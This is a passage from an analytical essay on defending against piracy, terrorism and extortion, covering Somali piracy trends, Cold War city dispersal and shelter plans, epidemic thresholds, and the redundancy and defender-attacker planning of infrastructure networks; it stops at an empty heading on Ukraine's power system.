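Hijackings fell by a factor of 24.5 between 2010 and 2013, as attacks fell by a factor of 14.6 and the success rate by a factor of 1.7. On a logarithmic scale, where the order in which the two changes are counted doesn't matter, fewer attacks account for about 84% of the fall. The split is only approximate, because one more hijacking among the 15 attacks of 2013 would have raised that year's success rate from 13% to 20%. Still, most of the decline clearly came from pirates attacking less often. The two ships they hijacked in 2013 were free within a day, after navies intervened.

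### Why the attempts fell

Hardened ships could have caused much of this indirectly, since failure discourages imitators. The best evidence comes from aircraft. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) describes earlier work by Robert Holden on American hijackings between 1968 and 1972. Each successful hijacking for extortion led on average to two more attempts, with a median delay of 44 days, while unsuccessful hijackings led to no detectable increase.

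If every successful hijacking inspires two more attempts, an attempt with a 40% chance of success leads to 0.8 more on average. Each of those leads to another 0.8, and so on, for a total of five attempts, including the first, and two successes. With a 20% chance of success, the total is about 1.7 attempts and a third of a success, so halving the success rate cuts hijackings by five-sixths. Pirates may not copy one another at this rate, but the order of events off Somalia fits the pattern. The success rate fell in 2011, and attempts collapsed the year after.

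Lower odds of success alone would hardly have made piracy unprofitable. Welch mentions a $3 million ransom for a Saudi tanker seized in 2008. At that price, the average attack was worth about $670,000 in 2010 and about $350,000 in 2011, a lot of money for a few men in a skiff. Unless ransoms collapsed, the costs and dangers must have risen too. As SafeSeas' *The Decline of Somali Piracy* points out, armed guards added the risk of being shot.

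Navies also made piracy more dangerous for pirates. In the last quarter of 2011, they disrupted at least 20 pirate groups before the groups could threaten merchant ships. Groups stopped this early aren't included in the count of attacks, so patrols could have reduced attempts even if they deterred no one.

The case for prosecutions is more mixed. SafeSeas quotes the American counter-piracy coordinator, Donna Hopkins, who said 1,148 suspected or convicted pirates were in custody in 21 countries. Welch cites an estimate by Jack Lang, a United Nations adviser, that 90% of captured pirates go free because governments don't want the expense of trying them. Both figures may be right. Locking up more than a thousand men removes a good part of the pirates, even if a 90% chance of release does little to deter the rest.

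Conditions ashore were changing at the same time. RANE reports that the authorities in Puntland, a semi-autonomous region of Somalia, captured 150 pirates in a two-week operation in October 2011. The militant group al-Shabaab had reportedly taken over the area around one pirate port that February, and a severe drought probably sent some pirates home to their families. In May 2012 the European force attacked a pirate base on the coast. Hopkins also said coastal communities had begun to drive the pirates out.

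Guards, patrols, arrests and raids all increased within about two years, so annual totals do not show how much each one affected the number of attempts. The halving of the success rate in 2011 is easier to explain. It must have come mainly from what happened once skiffs approached ships, and trials in Kenya do little to make a ship harder to board. The more likely causes are the ships' own defences, such as razor wire, and warships close enough to help.

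### The return of the pirates

After Somali piracy declined, SafeSeas predicted that governments would cut naval spending and that shipowners would neglect precautions and stop hiring guards. Welch puts the price of a four-man guard team at $45,000, which is 1.5% of a $3 million ransom. More than 20,000 ships a year passed through the Gulf of Aden, and even in 2010 Somali pirates took only 49 ships across the whole region, or fewer than one for every 400 of those passages. Counting only the ransom, guards cost the average ship more than they saved, even at the height of the crisis. They made sense for slow ships with low sides, or for owners who gave proper weight to the crew's captivity, which averaged six months.

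The IMB recorded eight Somali incidents in 2024, five in 2025, and 13 in the first seven months of 2026, according to MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026). Attacks in 2026 were still at about a tenth of their 2010 and 2011 level. In Bloomberg's *Piracy Observer Says Somali Incidents Rising as Navies Stretched* (2026), Cyrus Mody of the IMB linked the rise to warships in the region being busy with other threats. The Iran war and Houthi attacks on shipping were both occupying the same navies. This supports the view that patrols had been holding piracy down, but the rise may have had other causes. Jacob Clasen, the deputy head of Danish Shipping, also blamed drought, illegal fishing, economic hardship and weak government in Somalia.

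The success rate is more alarming, because pirates took eight of the 15 ships they attacked in the first nine months of 2026, compared with two of 15 in 2013. Part of the difference may come from how incidents were counted. The Maritime Executive's *Pirates Hijack Bulker Off Yemen in the 25th Recorded Incident of 2026* (2026) reports 25 incidents by 10 September, and eight hijackings out of 25 would be 32%. That is still above the rate for 2010, most likely because the pirates were finding poorly protected ships.

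The tanker *Asana* had no armed team when pirates boarded it on 17 July, according to MarineLink's *Armed Assailants Seize Chemical Tanker Off Yemen* (2026), and they still held it more than four months later. On 28 November six armed pirates boarded the container ship *Marsa Virgo* in the same waters. Schuler's *Pirates Abandon Containership in Gulf of Aden, All Crew Safe* (2026) reports that the crew took refuge in the citadel, the pirates left, and the ship resumed its voyage. The authorities have not said why the pirates left, so the citadel's role is uncertain.

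### Where attackers go instead

A defence can protect one target and still achieve little overall if it causes displacement, where attackers move to a less protected target or method. When wire and guards made the deck harder to reach, pirates began using the pilot door, a small opening lower in the hull, so guards strung wire around that too. RANE expected pirates who met armed guards to break off and look for one of the roughly 75% of ships in the Gulf of Aden that had no armed guards.

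In 2026 pirates also went after dhows and fishing boats, which bring in much less money. They reportedly released at least two Iranian dhows for $40,000, though officials have not confirmed this. Pirates can also use a captured dhow as a mother ship. They seized the *Fahad 4* on 25 April and used it three days later in an attempted attack on a merchant ship. MSCIO's *Weekly Report* (2026), from the European Union's maritime security centre, describes mother ships that carry pirates up to 600 nautical miles offshore, as far as a 25-knot warship can travel in a day.

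Welch suggests that piracy also shifted across the continent to the Gulf of Guinea, but the attackers there were mostly different people. Somali attacks fell by 222 between 2011 and 2013, while attacks in the rest of the world rose by 47, from 202 to 249. Even if all 47 extra attacks had been displaced from Somalia, they would have offset about a fifth of the fall, and many of them were probably petty thefts from ships at anchor in Indonesia. The Somali pirates' activities on land are harder to count, but SafeSeas cites United Nations investigators who found that the pirates had gone into other illicit businesses.

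The best-known evidence that attackers change methods comes from terrorism. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used a statistical model to predict the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of every type, and tested whether the level shifted when a new policy began. Metal detectors at airports reduced skyjackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building with people inside, increased. Fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. Sandler later told the NSF, the American science-funding agency, that the victims were officials and soldiers outside the protected compounds.

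After the metal detectors came in, terrorists still took hostages, but in other places. When embassies were hardened, by contrast, terrorists shifted from sieges to assassinations, which left them with fewer hostages to bargain over. Hardening the embassies may therefore have weakened the terrorists' bargaining position but still cost lives.

Airlines in the United States suffered 11 hijackings between 1973 and 1976. The economist William Landes, whose work Dugan and colleagues also summarise, estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more if the government had not introduced compulsory screening with detectors and the chance of catching hijackers had stayed at its 1972 level. By his estimate, the two changes together prevented about 80% to 85% of the hijackings that would otherwise have happened.

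Dugan and colleagues tested the deterrent effect again with data on 828 attempted hijackings before 1986. They estimated how the time between attempts changed when a new policy began. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less frequent overall. However, the policies they studied significantly reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not by terrorists.

This fits badly with Enders and Sandler's account. If metal detectors did not turn terrorists away from aircraft, they cannot have turned them towards kidnapping, and something else must explain the increase in kidnappings. The conflict may be less serious than it looks, because the two studies used different data and a real effect on a small group of hijackers can fail to reach statistical significance. Displacement is well documented in other settings. Ransomware gangs, for example, added data theft when backups made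 encryption less profitable. But the size of the effect for terrorism is uncertain.

### Dividing a budget when the attacker is watching

If attackers look for the weakest target, a defender has to protect each place with the others in mind. *The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes the usual model of this, in which the government chooses its defences first and the terrorists then choose their attacks.

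Suppose a town has a hospital worth 100, a waterworks worth 60 and a library worth 20. An attack on an unguarded building always succeeds, and each guard posted at a building lowers the chance of success there by ten percentage points. The town can afford 12 guards. The attacker sees where they are posted and strikes where the expected damage is greatest.

| Guards at hospital, waterworks, library | Expected damage at hospital | At waterworks | At library | Damage the attacker can expect |
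|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 60 | 36 | 12 | 60 |
| 10, 2, 0 | 0 | 48 | 20 | 48 |
| 7, 5, 0 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

When an attacker can choose the target, the town does best to guard the hospital until it is no more attractive than the waterworks, and then to strengthen both together. The library should get no guards until the other two are down to its level of 20, which takes about 15 guards. If the town instead posted ten guards at the hospital, the attacker would go to the waterworks. Posting all ten there would be right if the danger were accidents that guards could prevent and that were equally likely at each building, because a guard saves 10 at the hospital when an accident happens, compared with 6 at the waterworks and 2 at the library.

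Robert Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) shows that the general rule for protecting independent sites is to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. Powell also considers spending on borders or intelligence, which may protect every site at once, and threats that are partly deliberate and partly natural, such as disease.

If the attacker is an extortionist, the last column shows the most the town would pay. If making a threat costs 15, the town needs at least 20 guards to make every threat unprofitable and stop the demands altogether: nine at the hospital, eight at the waterworks and three at the library. The library needed no guards when the budget was small, but it needs some to meet this aim.

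In *Choosing What to Protect* (2007), Vicki Bier, Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson show that a defender who does not know what the attacker wants may prefer to leave a place vulnerable even when protecting it would cost nothing. Suppose the town faces an attacker who hates books and values destroying the library at 50. With seven, five and no guards at the three sites, the attacker goes for the library and the town loses 20. If volunteers made the library impregnable for free, the attacker would turn to the hospital or the waterworks, and the town would expect to lose 30.

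This trick should not work on an extortionist, who cares about what the town would pay and not about books. A threat to the library is worth at most 20 to the extortionist, however much they dislike the library. Powell's rule therefore suits extortion rather well, provided the extortionist knows what the town values.

Bier and her co-authors also find that a defender does better to plan centrally than to leave each location to protect itself. Suppose, for example, that pirates will attack one of two identical ships with different owners, choosing the easier target or tossing a coin if there is no difference. Losing a ship costs its owner 100. Razor wire costs 5 per ship and lowers an attack's chance of success from 40% to 30%.

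Without wire, each owner has an even chance of being attacked and expects to lose 20. If one owner fits wire, the pirates choose the other ship, so the first owner pays only 5 and the second now expects to lose 40. The second therefore fits wire too. Each then pays 5 and expects to lose another 15, for a total of 20, so neither is better off than before, although both acted sensibly. At that price, wire is worth buying for the two ships together only if it deters the pirates from attacking at all.

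## Spreading out and sheltering populations

Guards can protect a hospital or a ship, but no country can post them at every home, and they cannot stop a missile. Governments that wanted to protect whole populations have instead tried to spread people out or build shelters where they already live. Spreading people out lowers f, the share of what the victim values that is lost in one successful attack.

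Germany dispersed its factories in the Second World War. *War against the Center* (Galison 2001) describes how Allied planners targeted ball bearings because so much machinery needs them and one complex at Schweinfurt made about 52% of Germany's supply. In October 1943 more than 200 aircraft raided the complex. They destroyed a tenth of the machinery, and some 600 airmen died. The Germans then scattered production, and by the time 800 aircraft attacked Schweinfurt in August 1944, half the factory had been moved. Aircraft makers split their work among hundreds of sites, many in forest clearings, and built more airframes in 1944 despite the bombing.

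Dispersal worked because the Allies had to fly another dangerous mission for every site, and often wrecked only part of it. A single atomic bomb, however, could wreck a city. American analysts who surveyed Hiroshima noticed that the big factories on the outskirts had escaped serious damage, while the hospitals, mostly in the centre, were in ruins. By 1946 they were recommending a partial dispersal of American cities.

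### Plans to break up the cities

Some of the earliest plans are in a folder titled *Dispersal of Population, Government and Industries* among the papers of the physicist Leo Szilard at the University of California, San Diego. The sociologist Louis Wirth, the economist Lawrence Klein and at least one unnamed writer wrote them, probably between autumn 1945 and spring 1946. Wirth quotes the preliminary official report on Hiroshima, and in April 1946 Klein published an article on dispersal with the economist Jacob Marschak and the physicist Edward Teller.

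Wirth lists 16 drawbacks of big cities, from slums and traffic to vulnerability in war. People accept these drawbacks because cities offer better jobs, more culture and more freedom. Wirth doubts that the great hospitals, specialist shops and opera houses could exist without a metropolis. A family that moves out gives all this up, and the city it leaves is still nearly as good a target.

Wirth counted 92 American cities with more than 100,000 people. Cutting each to that size would have meant building 286 new cities, at about $15 billion a year for ten years. If the safe limit were 50,000, it would have meant building 703. The government would also have had to restrict where people could live indefinitely, or the old cities would have grown back.

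Klein estimated that rebuilding the main metropolitan districts and strategic industries would cost $132 billion in 1934 prices: $43 billion for houses, $59 billion for private plant and $30 billion for government plant. Over a decade, that is about $13 billion a year, slightly more than the country spent on construction in 1942. Klein thought Americans could afford it and still consume more than ever, because they no longer had to make munitions. Ptak (2010), a bookseller who blogs about the history of science, thinks the published version greatly underestimated the cost of 20 million new houses and a rerouted national infrastructure. According to a press report, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Szilard told a Senate committee that dispersal would take the United States ten years at $20 billion a year. He thought the Soviet Union could do it in two or three years.

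The unsigned memorandum makes a more damaging objection because it also counts the attacker's costs. If the 66 million Americans in the larger towns all moved to towns of 10,000, they would fill 6,600 towns, which 6,600 bombs would destroy. Twenty plutonium plants, costing $5 billion in all, could make 1,000 bombs a year, so an enemy would have one for every town in under seven years. Even a milder dispersal, into towns of up to 100,000, would cost $200 billion and take at least 25 years. The $5 billion leaves out uranium and bombers, but even if the true figure were several times higher, the attacker would still spend far less than the dispersal would cost.

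Wirth also considered changing the shape of cities. Suppose a town covers nine square miles, and a bomb flattens everything within a mile and a quarter, as the Hiroshima bomb did. If the town is three miles square, a bomb on its centre destroys 55% of it. If it is one mile wide and nine miles long, the same bomb destroys only 27%, which halves f, because about half the blast area is open country. Protecting large cities this way would be harder, since Wirth reckoned that a ribbon-shaped Chicago would have been about 200 miles long.

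### What the 1951 policy moved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two years later President Truman approved an Industrial Dispersion Policy and ordered every federal department to follow it (letter, Truman Library, 1951). According to Time's *Spread Out*, new defence plants had to be 10 to 20 miles from established industrial centres and other key plants. Firms that built closer in would lose government contracts, tax preference and allocations of controlled materials.

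A month before Truman's order, Albert Rains, a congressman from Alabama, had tried to force new defence plants into less populated inland areas, but a coalition from the industrial states of the north-east and the Great Lakes defeated him in Congress. Truman's order was weaker but still caused an outcry in Congress, as Time reported. As Galison explains, the policy applied only to new industry, kept dispersal within existing market areas and ruled out building up one region at another's expense.

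Each community worked out its own danger zone. Local planners slid transparent four-mile circles over a map until a circle took in 16,000 workers in war-related industries or 200,000 residents. They joined the centres of these circles to outline a target zone, then drew a line ten miles further out, and new plants were supposed to go beyond that line. Firms applying for the tax relief had to include the maps.

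By June 1955, projects worth $30 billion had qualified for tax relief. That figure measures what firms planned to build, so it is weak evidence of what the policy changed. Factories and families were already leaving city centres because of housing shortages, land prices, racial tension and better roads, so many of these plants might have gone to the same places anyway. Ptak (2015) quotes an admission from a congressional civil defence hearing for 1960 that "there is no active program of dispersion". The policy probably pushed some new plants outwards, but it left the big cities in place.

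### Larger weapons, and more of them

Hydrogen bombs undid much of the reasoning behind these distances. In *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense*, a 1952 study for the research organisation RAND, Hitch and Capron estimated how many Americans would die if bombs fell on the largest urban areas without warning, assuming no shelters and no evacuation. The table gives deaths in millions.

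| Number of bombs | Atomic, about 150 kilotons | Hydrogen, 5 megatons | Hydrogen, 25 megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| 25 | 6 | 16.6 | 26.6 |
| 50 | 9 | 22.6 | 34.3 |

Five of the largest bombs would kill 11.9 million people, which is more than 50 atomic bombs would kill. A 25-megaton bomb collapses all housing within seven miles, so it would destroy the nine-square-mile town whether the town was laid out as a square or a ribbon.

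Hitch and Capron rejected general dispersal partly because of the expense. If the country spent everything it produced above current consumption on dispersal, by 1960 it would have a scattered economy somewhat smaller than the one it already had. They also thought dispersal might provide very little protection. If the country scattered only its cities, or only its refineries and steelworks, the enemy could attack whichever remained concentrated. Bombs were also cheap enough for the Soviet Union to add them faster than the United States could add towns. They doubted that general dispersal was compatible with free enterprise and democracy, because the government would have to decide where every plant went or frighten people into moving. They preferred to disperse military bases and a few critical facilities, and to stockpile equipment.

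Eleven years later Clark Abt of the defence contractor Raytheon took a more favourable view in *Military Technology and the Survival of Cities*, a January 1963 study for the Pentagon that the Department of Defense released in full in 2024. The study assumes that everyone has a fallout shelter, that no missile fails, and that each missile destroys only one town. For a country of 200 million people, the largest safe town population is then the number of deaths the country is prepared to risk divided by the number of enemy missiles. Abt worked this out for 100 missiles, and for 1,000 missiles with half the population surviving. The other figures follow from the same division.

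| Share of people who survive | Largest town, 100 missiles | Largest town, 1,000 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 75% | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| 90% | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 95% | 100,000 | 10,000 |

If the number of missiles grows tenfold, towns have to be a tenth of the size to be safe. Abt therefore wanted arms control to cap that number, since otherwise the safe size would keep shrinking after people had moved.

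Abt did not expect interceptor missiles to save the cities. An interceptor's radar can't tell the real warhead from light decoys until they reach the atmosphere, where they behave differently, and a very large warhead could set a city on fire from above the atmosphere. Dispersal would make interception even harder, because interceptors work best when everyone lives in a few small, dense areas. Abt thought they might work against nuclear blackmail by a country with only a few primitive missiles.

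To compare dispersal with blast shelters, Abt divided a city into rings around a 5-megaton explosion. Near the centre, hardly anyone would survive in either a blast shelter or a fallout shelter. Between three and five miles out, blast shelters might save nearly 100,000 people per city, though perhaps half of them would die later from radiation and other hardships. Firestorms would use up the oxygen, so the shelters would need their own air supply. Abt concluded that it would be cheaper to thin out these rings, put parks between the buildings and give everyone a fallout shelter.

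The costs behind this conclusion are only illustrations, and they favour dispersal. Abt supposes that a blast shelter for 1,000 families might cost $100 million, or $100,000 per family. Giving 100 large employers $1 million each in tax relief would cost the same and might move 100,000 families out of danger, at $1,000 per family. Hitch and Capron had estimated far less for a communal blast shelter, about $150 per person. The dispersal figure also leaves out the cost of new houses, roads and schools. Abt argued that the country would build those anyway as old buildings wore out, which is reasonable if dispersal takes several decades but not if the danger is five years away.

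Commuting was another problem. Abt thought that keeping concentrations in the Boston area well below 500,000 people would require some commuters to live about 75 miles out instead of 15. Because they would not accept spending longer travelling, average speeds would have to rise from 20 to 100 miles an hour. Even then, Abt admitted that if an enemy aimed 100-megaton bombs at the cities themselves, the case for dispersal and shelters was so weak that many people would conclude against both.

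Dispersal looks better against an extortionist with only a few weapons. By Hitch and Capron's figures, ten 25-megaton bombs could have killed 17 million Americans in the cities of 1952. If the same people had lived in well-separated towns of 100,000, ten bombs could have killed at most a million, a reduction of 94%, although a superpower could still have killed half the country. But a government would have to disperse its population in advance, because it can't rebuild its cities once an extortionist appears.

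Abt also noticed that protecting one kind of target can displace the threat onto another. While missiles sit exposed on the ground, an enemy has good reason to aim at them first. Once they are in hardened silos or submarines, attacking them achieves little, and threatening civilians in cities becomes more useful for bargaining.

### Shelters where people live

Shelters avoid the expense of moving everyone. Hitch and Capron estimated that blast shelters for the whole population of America's major cities would cost about $5 billion. With enough warning, the shelters would reduce deaths from 5-megaton bombs by a third, but those from 25-megaton bombs by less than 10%.

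A shelter programme can be well worth building even though it does little to discourage extortion. With shelters, ten 5-megaton bombs would kill about 6.7 million people instead of 10 million. If the attack happened, the programme would save 3.3 million lives for about $1,500 each, and it is hard to think of a better use of the money. But an extortionist threatening the attack would still have 6.7 million hostages. The government's exposure would fall by a third, and the threat would be nearly as profitable as before. With the larger bombs, more than 15 million people would still be at risk.

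The United States never built a shelter system on this scale. Federal civil defence officials proposed a national system in 1956 that would have cost about $32 billion, or roughly $190 per American, but President Eisenhower did not adopt it. The programme that followed under President Kennedy mostly marked and stocked existing basements in city centres as fallout shelters. As Abt pointed out, those basements would be useful only if the attack came during working hours, and even then most children would be at home in the suburbs.

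Switzerland and Finland put shelters under the buildings where people live. Switzerland has more shelter places than residents, and Finland has about 4.8 million places for 5.6 million people. Over several decades, both countries required developers to include shelters in new buildings, when builders were digging foundations anyway. In the early 2020s, a Swiss developer who didn't build a shelter paid up to 800 francs per place, although building a place can cost more. Hitch and Capron's $150 would be roughly $1,800 in 2025 prices, so American shelters would not have been unusually expensive per head. But the Americans wanted protection within a few years, while the Swiss and Finns had been adding it one building at a time. Germany, which gave up most of its Cold War shelters, had places for less than 1% of its people in 2025 and was looking for basements and tunnels to convert.

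A public shelter gathers people in one place, so it can raise f if the attacker has a weapon that gets through the roof. In March 2022 Russian aircraft bombed a theatre in Mariupol where hundreds of Ukrainian civilians had taken refuge. Amnesty International confirmed at least a dozen deaths and thought there were probably many more, while the Associated Press estimated about 600. Israel requires a reinforced room in each new flat, so families shelter separately. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel in June 2025, a few of them in reinforced rooms that took a direct hit. The rooms alone don't explain the low total, because interceptors destroyed most of the missiles and sirens gave people time to reach cover.

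### A weapon that spreads by itself

Distance protects people from a bomb because the bomb destroys only what is near it. But a pathogen multiplies, and infected people carry it from town to town, so Abt's 2,000 towns of 100,000 people would give little protection against it if residents kept travelling between them.

The size of an outbreak depends on how many others each patient infects. If each infects three, one case leads to 59,049 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner indoor air prevents half of all infections, each patient infects 1.5 others and the tenth round has about 58 cases. If respirators prevent 40% of the remaining infections, each patient infects 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out after about ten cases in all.

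A blast shelter protects only the people inside it, and each extra shelter saves roughly as many lives as the last. But defences against an epidemic have a threshold. Once each case leads, on average, to fewer than one more, nearly everybody is safe, including people who never wore a respirator, and the extortionist has lost almost all of the hostages. Just short of the threshold, the same defences slow the epidemic, but a large part of the population may still catch the disease.

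Filters, ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light can make indoor air safer, and a respirator that seals to the face protects its wearer. Unlike a vaccine, they work before anyone has identified the pathogen, though they would do little against one spread by food or insects rather than through the air. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, proposes protective equipment for the workers who keep food, water and power supplies going, early detection of new pathogens, and germicidal lights in shared buildings. The equipment has to be in place beforehand, because in a fast epidemic everyone will want to buy it at once.

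Isolation is meant to keep the pathogen out. Suppose a territory admits 1,000 travellers a week, 1% of them are infected, and quarantine misses one infected traveller in 100. On average, an infected person gets through every ten weeks. If the territory admits only 50 travellers a week, that happens about once in four years. The size of the resulting outbreak depends on conditions inside the territory. If each case infects 0.9 others, the outbreak averages about ten cases, but if each infects three, it can become an epidemic.

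The best evidence that whole populations can isolate themselves comes from COVID-19. In *Pandemic refuges* (2023), Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams studied China and Western Australia, which both kept the virus at low levels through the first two years of the pandemic. Earlier writers had mostly looked to island nations as refuges, but neither of these places is one. Western Australia is remote and thinly populated, but it is part of a larger country, and China has long land borders and some of the world's most crowded cities. Both kept trading with the outside world, so keeping the virus out did not require complete self-sufficiency.

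In both places, two years of successful isolation only delayed the virus, and the value of the delay depended on what people did with it. Western Australia reopened its border in March 2022, when most of its people had been vaccinated. China abandoned its controls that December, and the virus spread through most of the population within weeks.

An engineered pathogen would be harder to stop by closing borders. COVID-19 reached most places with travellers, whereas an attacker could release a pathogen inside the border, in several cities at once, and release it again after the first outbreak ended. If symptoms took a long time to appear, the pathogen could spread before anyone thought of closing a border. A small sealed refuge might keep some people alive even then, but the attacker could still threaten everyone outside it.

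Isolation also leaves an extortionist some leverage, even when it works perfectly. Suppose a release would do 100 worth of harm to an unprepared country, and closing the borders would prevent all of the deaths but do 30 worth of harm through lost trade and separated families. The country would still pay up to 30 to avoid closing them. If it had fitted its buildings with filters and lamps to clean the air, so that a release would do only 5 worth of harm, it would pay no more than 5. It would already have spent the money on that equipment, so an extortionist could not charge for sparing it the expense.

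## Infrastructure that keeps working after an attack

Shelters and air filters can keep people alive through an attack, but within days those people need water, heat and electricity from outside. These services make good hostages because a small amount of equipment serves many people. In one week of November 2026, Russian strikes damaged ten of one power company's facilities around Kyiv, and more than 203,000 families lost electricity, according to *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026). Blackouts can also stop the pumps that supply water and heating. *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity* (Singh, 2026) describes the strikes on Ukraine's grid as a threat to electricity, water and heating.

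Services are easier to protect than people in one respect, because hardly anyone is attached to a particular transformer and a working replacement makes up for its loss. The harm depends on how long the service is down. If 100,000 homes lose power for three hours, they lose 300,000 home-hours of electricity. If repairs take four days, they lose 9.6 million, or 32 times as much, and in winter the harm probably grows faster than that, as homes cool and pipes freeze. Fast repair therefore lowers exposure in the same way as the town's ability to restore its medicines.

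### The N−1 rule

Engineers build redundancy into these services, for example by adding a second route or normally running a power line at half its capacity. Their usual standard is the N−1 rule, which requires a system of N parts to keep serving everybody after losing any one of them. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) mentions that a grid operator may run this check thousands of times a day.

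N−1 works well against accidents, because independent parts rarely fail together, but an attacker who can break two parts will choose the worst pair.

*Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2015) shows how much difference this makes in an imaginary city where two depots supply fuel to 14 places. Sending a barrel along one link costs $1, and leaving a place without its barrel costs $10. With every link working, the total cost is $25. The table shows what happens when the defender protects the best possible set of links and an attacker then cuts the most damaging set.

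| Links cut | Places without fuel if no link is protected | Cost, none protected | Cost, one protected | Cost, five protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $33 | $32 | $27 |
| 2 | 5 | $62 | $50 | $40 |
| 3 | 8 | $87 | $80 | $43 |
| 4 | 11 | $113 | $82 | $55 |
| 5 | 13 | $131 | $104 | $59 |

The network meets the N−1 rule, so a single cut only forces the fuel to take a longer route. The second cut leaves five places without fuel. After that, each cut does about as much damage as the last, so an extortionist who can threaten more cuts can demand more. Protecting five links makes the costs rise much more slowly with each cut.

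### How much redundancy a network needs

Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, wanted to know how a communications network could survive a nuclear attack. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) defines a redundancy level of one as the fewest links that can connect every station, so a network with three times as many links has a redundancy level of three. Baran simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations and counted only the surviving stations that were still in the largest connected group.

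If an attack destroys half the stations, no wiring can keep more than half of them in contact. Baran found that a redundancy level of about three came close to this limit even under very heavy attack, and that more links added little. But the networks could withstand attacks only up to a certain level, beyond which the surviving stations quickly lost contact with one another.

These results assume that every station can send a message by any route that still exists. Baran also tried giving each pair of stations three separate routes fixed in advance, but this worked much less well. Suppose a route passes through ten stations, each with an 80% chance of surviving. The route survives about 11% of the time, and at least one of three such routes survives about 29% of the time. A network that can find new routes after the attack can piece one together from the surviving parts of all three.

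An attacker could still cut the network in half, but would need many weapons to do it. In Baran's example, 32 links crossed the dividing line, and each weapon had a 50% chance of destroying its target. The attacker would need 288 weapons, or nine for each link, to have a better than 90% chance of cutting them all. Dispersal gave the town the same advantage when an attacker had to attack each storehouse separately.

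Baran's stations all had similar numbers of links, but many real networks have a few hubs with far more links than the other points. In 2000, Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared the two kinds in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, using simulated networks of 10,000 points and 20,000 links. They removed points either at random or starting with those that had the most links. In the network with hubs, removing 5% of the points at random didn't change the average distance between the remaining points, because most of those removed had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled that distance.

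The network with hubs broke into fragments after it lost about 18% of its points in a targeted attack. The evenly wired network held together until it had lost about 28%, and it made little difference whether the losses were targeted. On a map of the internet with 6,209 points, removing the biggest hubs, 3% of the points, was enough to break it apart. An operator who has seen the network survive years of random breakdowns could therefore badly overestimate how well it would withstand an attack.

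Power grids behave somewhat differently, because electricity follows physical laws rather than the shortest route on a map. When one line fails, its current spreads over many others, and some may overload and switch off too. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated such cascades in 40 areas of the eastern American grid and compared the resulting blackouts with measures based only on the map of connections.

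The number of connections to power stations left intact was only loosely related to the size of the blackout. Many attacks that left more than 90% of those connections intact still caused very large blackouts. Targeting the points that carried the most power was still far more damaging than attacking at random. Removing ten points at random blacked out 20% of demand on average, while removing the ten that carried the most power blacked out 72%. Removing the ten that carried the least blacked out only 5%. An earlier model had suggested that attacks on such minor points could be unusually destructive, which would have led a defender who relied on it to protect the wrong substations.

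### Protecting a network against the worst attack

A hospital and a library can be ranked by how much the town would lose if each were attacked, which was enough to divide guards between separate buildings. Parts of a network are harder to rank, because the value of one line depends on which others are still working. Brown and his co-authors deal with this by modelling three moves. The defender chooses what to protect, the attacker sees this and chooses the most damaging strike, and the defender then reroutes the service as well as possible. In symbols, where w is the protection, x the attack and y the rerouting, the defender solves

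min over w, max over x, min over y of the loss.

Suppose a power station supplies the town's hospital, waterworks and library through a ring of four lines. The ring runs from the station to the hospital, then to the waterworks, the library and back to the station. Each line can carry enough power for all three buildings. As before, the hospital is worth 100, the waterworks 60 and the library 20. If one line breaks, the operator sends power round the other way and no building loses supply. But the attacker can cut two lines.

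| Lines protected | Worst two cuts | Without power | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Station–hospital, library–station | All three | 180 |
| Station–hospital | Hospital–waterworks, library–station | Waterworks and library | 80 |
| Station–hospital, library–station | Hospital–waterworks, waterworks–library | Waterworks | 60 |
| Station–hospital, hospital–waterworks | Waterworks–library, library–station | Library | 20 |

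A planner with enough money for two lines would do better to protect a continuous path from the station to the hospital and on to the waterworks, which reduces the possible loss to 20. Protecting the two lines that the attacker would have cut, as a planner might naturally do, would leave a possible loss of 60. If a threat costs an extortionist 15 to make, demanding 20 is still worthwhile. Protecting the line from the waterworks to the library as well would give every building a safe supply and leave the extortionist with nothing to threaten.

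A second line from the station to the hospital would reduce the loss from 180 to 80, as protecting the first line would. But if both lines hung from the same pylons, one strike would cut both and the loss would still be 180.

Brown and colleagues found the same trap in a standard test grid with 69 power lines, where the attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. Without protection, the worst attack cost about $915,000 an hour. A defender who first protected the four lines in that attack, and then chose the other four as well as possible, reduced the worst-case cost to $538,000. The best plan protected only two of those four lines and reduced it to $421,000.

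Little-known parts of a network may matter more than the famous ones. Alderson and colleagues describe a model of roads around San Francisco in which blocking a short stretch of one motorway for a day disrupted traffic more than closing any of the area's seven major bridges for the same time.

The model is deliberately pessimistic in assuming that the attacker knows the whole system and makes no mistakes. Brown and his co-authors defend this by noting that student teams could often find all the information they needed for a devastating attack in public sources. A more serious weakness is that the defender has to guess how many strikes the attacker can make. The best protection against two strikes can be quite different from the best protection against five, and defenses built of concrete are hard to move if the guess is wrong.

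### Ukraine's power system

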